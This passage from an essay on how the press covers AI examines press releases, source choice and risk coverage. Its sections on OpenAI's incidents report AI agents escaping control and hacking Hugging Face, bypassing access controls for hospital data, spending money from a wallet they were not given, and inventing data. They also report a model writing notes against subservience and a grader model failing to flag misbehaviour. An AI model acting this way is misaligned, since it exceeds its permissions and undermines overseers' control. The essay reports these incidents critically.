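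Specialists may also do well because they choose better stories. *Media coverage of health issues*, an Australian interview study from 2010, found that specialists had considerable freedom to select and pursue their own stories, and that they worked to keep weak ones out of the paper. Studies of published articles can't measure that second effect, because the weak stories never ran. In Cardiff's interviews, too, science reporters said they spent much of their time talking news desks out of bad stories. This could be among the most useful things a specialist does on AI, given how many press releases announce a breakthrough.

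Evidence from other subjects points the same way. Nieman Reports cites research showing that news organisations with climate or environment reporters are much more likely to connect extreme heat with climate change. Russell, a science writer, favours specialists, but she cites the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody's finding that years on the job predicted good science reporting better than formal training in science did. If that holds for AI, a newspaper can't replace an experienced reporter by hiring a computer science graduate.

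### The risk of going native

A specialist can get too close to the people she covers. The night editor of The Times of London warned Williams and Clifford about the danger of a correspondent "going native". The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued in 1987 that complex evidence makes science reporters trust scientists more than other sources, so many end up "retailing science and technology more than investigating them". Toby Murcott, a former BBC science correspondent, called wholesale support for a field "priesthood".

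The Australian scores don't settle this. A reporter who only repeated what a company told her would lose points on two of the ten criteria, those on independent experts and press releases. But many of the reviewers were clinicians and health researchers, and they judged stories by the standards of medicine, so a reporter who had absorbed those standards would score well even where the whole field was mistaken.

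The problem is worse with AI because many of the scientists a specialist needs to know work for the companies she covers, which may also be her next employers. Jack Clark covered AI for Bloomberg before becoming head of policy at Anthropic (Axios, 2024). When the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette was shrinking in 2006, its science editor left for a media relations job at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither move shows that the journalist had covered anyone too leniently, but layoffs make such jobs more attractive.

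Hashim had the opposite worry, that journalists had absorbed too little of what AI researchers believe. He thought many mistook sincere talk of human-level AI within a few years for marketing. He called their scepticism justified, given how often technologists had promised to change the world, but wanted them to treat the claim as a hypothesis and ask what would follow for the economy or politics. That was before the alarms of 2026, and reporters are probably less dismissive now. His advice is compatible with Nelkin's warning, since a reporter can work out what follows from a claim without accepting it. But she needs to know the field well enough to tell which of its beliefs rest on test results and which are guesses that all her sources share.

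Even good specialist reporting may not do much for readers. Williams and Clifford describe earlier Cardiff research on cloning and genetic medicine, where specialists wrote much of the coverage and scientists were the main sources, yet the public did not feel informed. People may have learned something anyway, but the researchers concluded that presenting science for its own sake was the approach least likely to engage them. Russell suggests pairing a science writer with a political reporter. In the database example, the science writer could explain the 14 runs out of 200 and the political reporter could find out who had bought the model and what the law required, though the newspaper would have to pay two people for one story.

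## Company press material

A newspaper that can't pay two people to work on one story can still get much of the material free from the company it is covering. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy called these arrangements "information subsidies" in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) quotes his definition, in which people with a stake in policy try to "increase the consumption of persuasive messages by reducing their costs". The subsidies include press releases, briefings, ready-made video and special reports. Companies, government departments and consumer advocates all supply them, though some can afford far more than others.

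With a subsidy, the supplier has done some of the reporter's work, and readers often can't tell how much. Quoting a company doesn't necessarily involve a subsidy. A reporter who phones a chief executive with her own question and prints the answer has done the work herself, and her readers can see who is speaking. Churnalism is publishing supplied text as news with hardly any changes. Lewis and colleagues cite a Daily Mail article about a hay fever vaccine that reproduced a press release from the drug company Cytos and added nothing.

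A newsroom can also add its own reporting to press material, or discard it. When the finance company Easymoney promoted its online mortgages with research claiming that young people were becoming more impatient, newspapers repeated the press release fairly uncritically, but BBC Radio 4 brought in a psychologist who criticised both the findings and the use of hasty research for publicity. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* reports that a television station in Indianapolis kept less than a quarter of the material it received over four weeks in 1987, and kept material from business and government least often.

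### How much supplied text reaches readers

The Cardiff team examined 2,207 domestic news items from five national newspapers and 402 from radio and television, from two weeks in the spring of 2006. For every item, they looked for press releases and news agency reports with the same content. About 19% of newspaper items and 17% of broadcast items came wholly or mainly from public relations material. Including agency copy and material from other media raised the newspaper figure to 60%. Only 12% of newspaper items had no discernible content from these sources.

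The 60% includes stories based on agency copy, so it doesn't measure corporate influence. Agency reporters are journalists too, and in the Australian medical study their stories scored better than those of general reporters. But press officers can reach newspapers through the agencies. Of the 259 stories that seemed to rest wholly on public relations material, 47% closely matched agency copy, and agency reporters complained of writing up to ten stories a day. Newspapers credited an agency for only 1% of their stories, so readers had little chance of noticing the agencies' role.

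The 19% is probably too low, because the researchers counted only what they could document, and a publicist who suggests an idea in conversation leaves no record. They classified a further 13% of newspaper items as stories that looked like public relations work but had no traceable source. They attribute the copying to newspapers adding pages without adding journalists, which is plausible, though a sample from a single spring can't show whether copying had increased. The nearest figure for AI, cited by Nielsen, is that nearly 60% of British news articles on the subject in 2018 concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. Companies were supplying many of the topics, whether or not reporters copied their words.

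Copying press material does the most harm when the material is wrong. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. It compared the releases, and 668 news stories about the same research, with the original papers.

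| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News stories that exaggerated after a sound release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The press releases may not have caused all of the exaggeration in the news, because reporters may be tempted to exaggerate the same results as press officers. Still, gaps this large are hard to explain unless reporters copied a good deal from the releases. Exaggeration also gained the universities little extra coverage. Exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get any coverage, a difference that could be due to chance, and releases with caveats about cause and effect did no worse than those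 without.

Sumner and colleagues could identify exaggeration by comparing each press release with the scientific paper it described. When an AI company launches a model, the closest equivalent to that paper is usually the company's own safety report, so a reporter who compares the press release with it is still relying on the company's account.

Some newsrooms now automate the rewriting. Kahn (2025), in *How news organizations should overhaul their operations*, reports that an editor at a London conference, whose rules barred him from naming her or him, described using AI to turn press releases into short articles. Human editors checked the results, and reporters had more time for original work. This may work well for news of a road closure. With an AI launch, an editor who compares the article with the press release will catch facts that the software invented but not the company's exaggerations,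 because an accurate summary preserves them. In Sumner's sample, 42% of the stories that followed a release with exaggerated advice did not repeat the exaggeration, whereas a perfectly faithful summariser would always repeat it.

### What a reporter can check in a day

AI companies supply several kinds of material, and some are much easier than others to test before a deadline.

| Material | What a reporter could check in a day | What only the company can know |
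|---|---|---|
| Launch post announcing a model | Whether the examples are real, and whether anyone outside has used the model | How many failures lie behind the examples |
| Benchmark table comparing scores on standard tests | Whether the tests are public, whether rivals took them under the same conditions, and whether the scores are already near the maximum | How many attempts it made and which results it left out |
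| Safety report | Whether the results cross limits that the company published earlier | What its testers saw but did not write up |
| Embargoed briefing | Very little, unless the company lets her show the material to an outside expert | What it told its staff not to discuss |
| Incident disclosure | What the owner of the affected website saw, and whether public logs agree | How many similar incidents it has found and kept private |

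Several of these checks need persistence more than technical skill. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) compared the event with OpenAI's own safety limits and quoted experts who thought the company might already have crossed them. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and two independent research firms published theirs the same day. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) could tell readers within hours what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed, because other organisations had already done the time-consuming work.

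### OpenAI's 19 incidents

AI companies supply much of the evidence of their products' dangers themselves, whereas press material in most industries praises the product and leaves outsiders to find the dangers. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI models, many of them working as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the incidents took place in May or June, but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent money from it to finish a task.

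Reporters would have struggled to find either case, because the evidence includes the models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write while working), which OpenAI holds. Even after the disclosure, Forlini couldn't ask the owners of the hospital data what had happened, because OpenAI hadn't named the website and didn't immediately answer her question about it.

The number 19 is also easy to misread because it is a count, not a rate. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a model that, during training, left itself notes not to be subservient to humans. This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent. That is 2.7% of the time if the model had 1,000 chances to write such a note, but almost never if it had ten million. Outsiders can't tell which is closer. A company that searches harder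 and publishes more will also have a longer list than one that keeps quiet, so a newspaper that ranked companies by disclosed incidents would favor those that disclose less.

OpenAI adopted its disclosure rules under pressure. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by the company's agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Less than two weeks later, it published a framework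 for voluntary disclosure and its first six cases. The researchers' reconstruction was also an information subsidy, since it gave every newsroom a finished investigation for free.

Outsiders can do this only when agents leave public traces. Fortune (2026) reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. An agent that misbehaves inside a company's network leaves no such public record. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) in a separate article that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover these events.

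OpenAI may not know everything either. The four cases it added in October all dated from June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. In the hospital case, it had used another AI model to grade the agent's work, and the grader didn't consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies had to add to their first accounts of the summer's incidents. A reporter who treats an early disclosure as complete will probably have to correct the story later.

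Company wording can also enter the news unnoticed. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* kept the description in quotation marks. The Associated Press report that ABC News ran as *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) used "concerning" in its headline without them. The word isn't flattering to OpenAI, but it is mild for incidents that include one model using exposed login credentials without permission and then inventing the data it had failed to find.

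### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Company warnings are harder to judge when the danger is also a selling point. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that the company did not plan to make it generally available. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Apple, Microsoft and other partners, along with more than 40 further organisations, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software, and Anthropic would provide up to $100 million in usage credits.

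A reporter could have confirmed some of this within a day by phoning the people who maintain the affected software. Anthropic described three sets of flaws that programmers had already repaired, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. For many other flaws, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, a reporter can't tell from the hash how serious the flaw is, or whether it is a flaw at all.

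Many of the first reports attributed the claims about Mythos to Anthropic. The New York Times story *Anthropic Claims Its New A.I. Model, Mythos, Is a Cybersecurity ‘Reckoning’* (2026), reposted by the blogger mrgiorgi, did so in its headline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, also attributed the claims of danger to the company, and raised the possibility that the real risks already existed. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) simply called the model "powerful". Attributing a claim is honest, but readers still don't know whether to believe it.

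Omitting a small detail could change the meaning of a story. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* opens with Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman eating a sandwich in a park when an early version of Mythos emails him that it has broken out of its test environment. The article then explains that researchers had asked the model to try to break out and to message Bowman. Without that explanation, a test of the model's abilities would read like an escape it had planned on its own.

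Ten days after the launch, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, described the public evidence as a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but not how often the model flagged sound code as flawed. The omission matters because an engineer can sort 1,000 real flaws from 100 false alarms, but not from a million. Schneier and Lie still thought that holding the model back was evidence of seriousness. But an expert quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* said that it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

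The British government's AI Security Institute, one outside body with access, reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

The fullest check came on 11 June, nine weeks after the launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, or working out how to use it in an attack. The research group measured exploitation by combining about 15 benchmarks into a single index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), so Anthropic's claim of a leap is well supported for exploitation.

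The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But a lot of new money had gone into the search, and older models might have found as many flaws on the same budget. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that figure has the same problem. The most telling case is curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several other AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

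Epoch AI also worked out why people had disagreed so sharply about the model. Some published scores came from an early version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the partners had received a much stronger one. Several tests were also so easy for both models that their scores bunched near the maximum. A reporter who knew to ask could have found out in an afternoon which version a score belonged to. Even this review relied partly on Anthropic's figures, including results from a test the company had designed.

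Some of those who had raised the alarm had second thoughts. Wiblin posted an explainer video a few days after the launch. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he responded to the complaint that the video had been too alarmist and put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In the comments under Schneier and Lie's essay, one reader dismissed the talk of danger as "pure marketing hype" and another observed that "Scary announcements are bad for sales". Both comments have some merit. Keeping a model off general sale costs a company revenue, but a bank's security team might badly want a model that is too dangerous to sell freely. Anthropic's announcement listed the prices that partners would pay once their credits ran out, and by October the company was offering a newer Mythos model to security professionals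 who qualified.

Internal correspondence could show what the company intended, but reporters seldom see any. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a blog post about Mythos leaked about two weeks before the launch, but blog posts are meant for the public, so it reveals little about what Anthropic's staff said to each other.

A danger that a company warns about could be real even if the company's motive for the warning is entirely commercial. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company would warn about a dangerous model 90% of the time. If she thinks it would warn just as often about a harmless model, the warning gives her no reason to change her estimate. If she thinks it would warn about a harmless model only 30% of the time, her estimate should rise to about 43%. Suspicion of marketing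 can therefore justify disregarding a warning, but it justifies an estimate below 20% only if she thinks the company warns more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones.

The reporter then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Anthropic gained from both of its claims about Mythos, but such evidence supports only the claim about exploiting flaws and leaves the claim about finding them unproved. A headline would have been wrong to call the whole announcement hype or to present all of it as established.

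The theory that AI companies publicise danger as marketing also fits some warnings much better than others. A company that warns that its model can break into almost any computer is telling customers that the model is very capable, whereas admitting that a model spent a stranger's money discourages customers from giving it unsupervised access to their accounts. If stories of danger reliably helped sales, OpenAI would have had good reason to publicise what its agents did to the German wiki, but it kept quiet until outsiders found the posts. It may now gain a reputation for candour by publishing incidents, and it hopes to work with regulators on common disclosure rules. Those are good reasons to publish real incidents, but they also give the company a reason to be selective about which ones.

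## Who is quoted and which risks are reported

AI companies publicise some of the dangers of their own products, so an article that relies entirely on company sources can still be frightening. Researchers studying whether the press hypes AI or exaggerates its dangers therefore have to count separately whom reporters quote, whether the articles are favourable, and which risks they mention. These counts take a long time to produce, so most of the content analyses below sampled articles published before the end of 2024, and none covers the alarms of autumn 2026.

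### British coverage in 2018

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Industry products and announcements prompted most of the articles, on subjects ranging from running shoes to sex robots. About 33% of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, and about 17% were academics. Industry sources outnumbered government sources by six to one. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Reporters often presented AI as the solution to problems such as cancer or coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether something else would work better.

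*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the Reuters Institute's announcement of these findings, gives the 33% as a share of articles, but it is a share of sources. If every article quoted one executive and two people from outside industry, industry would supply a third of the sources but appear in every article. In the announcement, Brennen linked the results to cuts in specialist reporting. That is plausible, though the study did not measure how much time or money the six newsrooms had.

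Some of the academics also had ties to companies, which made them less independent than they looked. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined how often 114 news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. The 16% of scholars with ties to a company got 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Scholars' citation counts had no detectable relation to how often they appeared in the news. Ten people in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the scholars received none.

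Company ties may not cause the extra coverage, because companies also hire academics who are already famous. But the British technology journalists whom the researchers interviewed gave a reason closely tied to money. Finding a new expert takes time, and that expert may say nothing usable, so a reporter on a deadline goes back to someone who answers quickly and speaks well. Some reporters also admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, so one interview can put the same scholar in a dozen articles.

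### Sources and tone before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on how sources relate to tone. It covers 208 articles about AI published in the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post between July 2021 and June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT launched. Three graduate students judged whether benefits or drawbacks dominated each article. Drawbacks ranged from a product that worked badly to the end of humanity. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles, drawbacks in 37%, and neither in the rest.

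The students also recorded whether the people an article cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Those with a stake included university researchers developing the product and companies selling it.

| Whom the article cited | Articles | Benefits dominated | Costs dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
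| Nobody invested in the product, or nobody at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

With groups this small, chance could shift each percentage by ten points or more, but it can't explain the 59-point gap between the top and bottom rows.

Quoting the company did not necessarily make the articles favourable, because different kinds of events call for different sources. A reporter writing about a new voice assistant will phone the company that makes it and write mostly about what the product can do. Coverage of Timnit Gebru, who lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team in a dispute over the technology, will quote Gebru and focus on the dispute. The sample also contained opinion pieces, whose writers can criticise AI without quoting anyone.

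Vicsek and colleagues did not adjust for the type of story, so nobody can tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the choice of sources. Suppose that articles about new products are favourable 80% of the time and articles about disputes 10% of the time, whoever the reporter quotes. If the 52 articles in the top row were 45 product stories and seven disputes, and the 41 in the bottom row were one product story and 40 disputes, the favourable shares would be about 71% and 12%, as in the table, even though the choice of sources had no effect. The real articles were surely not sorted so neatly, so some of the gap probably does come from the sources. A better test would compare articles about the same event that quoted different people. The researchers have made their data public, so someone could at least sort the 208 articles by type and repeat the comparison within each type.

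The newspapers also differed. Benefits dominated in 58% of the Journal's articles and costs in 27%. The figures were 38% and 43% for the Times, and 29% and 50% for the Post. The Journal, which writes for investors and business people, supplied 100 of the 208 articles and so accounts for the slightly favourable overall result. In the remaining articles, costs dominated in 46% and benefits in 34%.

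A reporter can quote only the company and still write a critical article. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% at the Times focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7% at the Journal. The researchers read these critical articles closely and found that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. A journalist needs to know the subject well to do that, which is a reason to keep the specialists newsrooms have been losing.

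Drawbacks dominated in 63% of the 35 articles that cited government sources, more than one might expect from officials who want to promote AI. They also dominated in 56% of the 32 articles that cited former company employees. Activists appeared in only eight articles, and drawbacks dominated in seven of them.

More than half of the articles (53%) mentioned technical limits or failures, such as IBM's inflated hopes for its Watson system. A quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and a fifth mentioned privacy or surveillance. Only five articles raised the prospect of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Negative articles in 2021 were much more likely to be about AI doing too little than about the possibility that it might do too much. Nine in ten articles concentrated on the present, so these newspapers were already publishing many of the stories about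 everyday AI that the scholars interviewed by Chubb and colleagues thought were missing.

Another study, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examined AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, which included ChatGPT's launch. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the researchers rejected the idea that these newspapers had simply hyped AI. The articles often described power struggles over AI, and all three papers compared it to nuclear weapons or to climate impacts. But the articles also tended to treat AI's arrival as inevitable. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to stop or resist the technology. An alarming article can therefore help a company in the same way as an enthusiastic one. However, readers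 may well conclude from a comparison with nuclear weapons that AI can be prevented.

### Who speaks for AI since ChatGPT

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted the people quoted or mentioned in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of those quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, and the other 33% came from government, universities, charities and elsewhere. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned were from civil society organisations.

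The 67% is about twice the British figure for 2018, but this doesn't show that industry's share has doubled, because the British study covered six outlets in a different country and may have counted repeated sources differently. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, so we can't calculate a margin of error. The 67% also combines quotations from executives selling products with quotations from executives answering accusations. One article in the sample reported unfavorable news for Elon Musk's company X, whose lawsuit against a group that researches online hate had been dismissed by a court.

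Barakat's observations about wording are harder to dismiss. People from technology companies were called "AI experts", while a professor at the University of California, Berkeley was called an "outside expert". Another article attributed warnings about jobs, disinformation and elections to "civil society groups and academics" without naming any of them, so readers could not look them up and judge their records as they could with the executives.

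Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy. The newspapers assigned responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. That seems reasonable for a problem that needs new laws, but it can also let the people who made a particular decision escape blame.

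Coverage also concentrates on a few companies. Carma, which monitors the media for corporate clients, examined 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 37 markets for its report on 2025, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026). OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic received 4%. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Musk 27%, while Dario Amodei, who talks about risk more than most of his rivals, received 4%. If Anthropic was using warnings to attract attention in 2025, they weren't very effective, although OpenAI had a much better-known product and the sample ends before Anthropic announced Mythos.

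### Which risks appear in the news

Counting sources shows little about whether readers hear of the dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles related to AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI, summarise each effect and sort the effects into categories. Many articles fell into more than one category, so the shares total more than 100%.

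| Risk category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Invasion of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Relying too much on AI, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, instructions for weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Loss of control, human extinction |
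| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, water use |

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories in the table. It appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI-related articles collected, including those that reported no harm. This figure may overstate the subject's prominence, because one sentence about extinction was enough to put an article in the category. But advanced AI risk is broader than the existential category. Help with building a biological weapon counts under content safety, and other serious dangers may be among the categories that the researchers left out.

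The researchers left out six of the 12 categories because the model sorted them too unreliably, so we don't know whether existential risk would also have ranked near the bottom of the full list. They checked the model's work against 1,060 effects they had sorted by hand and found that it had put about 15% in plainly wrong categories. Errors at that rate could easily change the order of content safety and existential risk, which are only a percentage point apart, but not the order of existential and societal risk.

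Another problem is that the researchers could retrieve only about 26% of the articles they wanted, mostly because the websites required payment or registration or the pages had disappeared. The sample probably misses much of the work of newspapers that rely on subscriptions, including some of those with the most AI reporters. It may better represent what people can read for free.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* is by the same team and covers news from the same period, so the two studies are not independent. The researchers sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories, none of which was existential risk. They put human extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and 20% of the American articles mentioned something in that category. People could quote the 20% or the 7.2% depending on whether they want to show that the press takes catastrophe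 seriously or neglects it. But the 20% also includes articles about chatbots whose safeguards break easily.

The category for malicious use, one of the main kinds of advanced AI risk, is just as easy to misread. It appeared in 31% of American articles and almost 39% of Australian ones, but right-leaning American outlets, where the share reached 43%, used much of this coverage to accuse the government and technology firms of making AI "woke". Left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories, and very few of their articles discussed terrorists getting advice on biological weapons.

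Political differences of this kind were already present in 2018, when Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about negative effects, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. One might expect the opposite from the arguments of 2026, when Fox News accused the broadcast networks of embracing an AI panic. Opinions may have changed since October 2024, particularly after President Trump called the extinction fears a hoax.

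### Present harms in a growing volume of news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a database that automatically collects news reports of harm from AI. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows that incidents have received more attention over time but make up a smaller share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an AAAI presentation about the same work, shows the number of incidents rising while their rate relative to all AI-related events stays stable. The measures differ, but neither shows harm making up a growing share of the coverage.

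Suppose a newspaper published 1,000 articles about AI last year, 200 of which reported a harm, and 2,000 this year, 300 of which did. Its readers saw 50% more articles about harms, but the share of AI articles that reported one fell from 20% to 15%. Critics could use these numbers to argue either that the press is obsessed with harm or that it is losing interest. Similarly, if articles about extinction fall from 8% to 4% of AI coverage while the total grows tenfold, readers see five times as many of them.

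The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reported incidents into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It also shows that attention shifts between harms, with some themes gaining a larger share of the coverage. But the database depends on news reports, so it can't distinguish a harm that became rarer from one that reporters stopped covering. Incidents in a town without reporters might never be counted.

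### How cautious is North American coverage?

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the lessons conveyed by 8,924 news articles about AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman used two language models to write a one-sentence moral for each article and pick keywords from it. Human readers checked a sample of 100 articles and found most of the keywords relevant.

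North American articles were more cautionary than those from the other three regions. Their morals more often featured scepticism, greed, exploitation and bias, and less often featured prosperity, progress and cooperation. The models also classified each article as positive, neutral or negative. About 33% of the North American articles about AI were classified as negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

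However, North American newspapers were also more negative than those elsewhere about subjects other than AI. The researchers examined 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same searches but were mainly about something else. In North America, 41% of these were negative, compared with 15% to 25% in other regions. North American newspapers were therefore less negative about AI than about other subjects, and the gap between North America and the other regions was about as large for those subjects as for AI.

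Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral. The difference fell to 5.0 points after they adjusted for how negative each article was. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks. A warning about AI usually makes an article negative, so adjusting for tone removes some real concern about AI along with the general negativity. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem, but the state controls the Chinese press, so a shortage of negative articles there may reflect what journalists can safely publish.

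Articles with a cautionary moral don't usually warn about losing control of AI either. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 6.7% of North American articles about negative effects, slightly below the average for all regions and below Europe's 9.0%. The negative North American articles that Piper and Pearman studied were concentrated in politics, law, entertainment and media, the newspapers' own industry. Articles about AI in healthcare, finance and computer chips were more often positive.

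The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) also found that business coverage was often positive. Researchers hand-coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and judged 47% positive and 32% neutral. Because these articles were all about companies using AI, we can learn little from them about how Danish journalists covered extinction or surveillance. Like the Wall Street Journal's results, the Danish results suggest that an article's subject has a lot to do with its tone.

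### How the findings fit the four complaints

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the methods measure different features of the same article. If the editor in the invented newsroom at the start had chosen a headline about the company's warning that its model might help someone build a bioweapon, a researcher who counts sources would find that almost all of them came from industry. One who measures tone would record a negative article, and one who codes risks would record a serious danger. All three would be right, but none of their results would show that the reporter hadn't checked the warning.

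The complaints therefore fit some studies much better than others. The table includes only support that comes from what the researchers measured.

| Study | Complaint it supports | Complaint it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Company hype | None |
| Reuters Institute on AI scholars | Company hype, through the choice of experts | None |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Company hype, in articles citing only invested people | Exaggerated catastrophe |
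| University of Manchester | None of the four exactly | Company hype in its simplest form |
| Allaham and colleagues on 27 countries | Neglect of catastrophic risk, and of environmental harm | Exaggerated catastrophe |
| *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* | None clearly | Neglect of present harms |
| Piper and Pearman | None clearly | Company hype, in North America |
| Barakat | Company hype, through the choice of sources | None |
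| Lee and Park | None clearly | Neglect of present harms |
| Carma on 2025 | Company hype, weakly | None |
| Constructive Institute | Company hype, in business coverage | None |
| OECD | Neglect of some present harms, weakly | None |

The charge of company hype has the most support, but much of that support concerns sources and topics rather than tone. The review of 30 papers that Nielsen cites found mostly positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics, which is closer to what critics mean by hype. The evidence on tone is more mixed after 2022. In North America at least, the evidence now better supports the criticism that reporters depend on companies than the criticism that they flatter them.

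The charge that the press exaggerates catastrophe has the least support, though counting articles can't refute it. A newspaper might mention extinction in only one article out of a hundred and get it badly wrong each time. Bode complains that reporters repeat frightening claims without evidence. To test that, researchers would need to compare each claim with the evidence available when the article appeared, as Sumner and colleagues did with health news. None of the studies in the table did this.

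The press has been accused of neglecting catastrophic risk. Existential risk clearly gets less space than jobs or privacy, but a count can't show whether 7% is too little. The studies also can't be used to test Torres's complaint, because none of them coded whether an article explained the ideology behind the race to superintelligence.

Present harms together get most of the attention, so the broad claim that the press neglects them looks weak. The claim is stronger for particular harms, such as environmental damage, which was almost absent from the 27-country sample, at 1.9%. This supports Lennard's worry about data centres, though the figure is probably out of date because local reporters now cover data centres as a regular beat.

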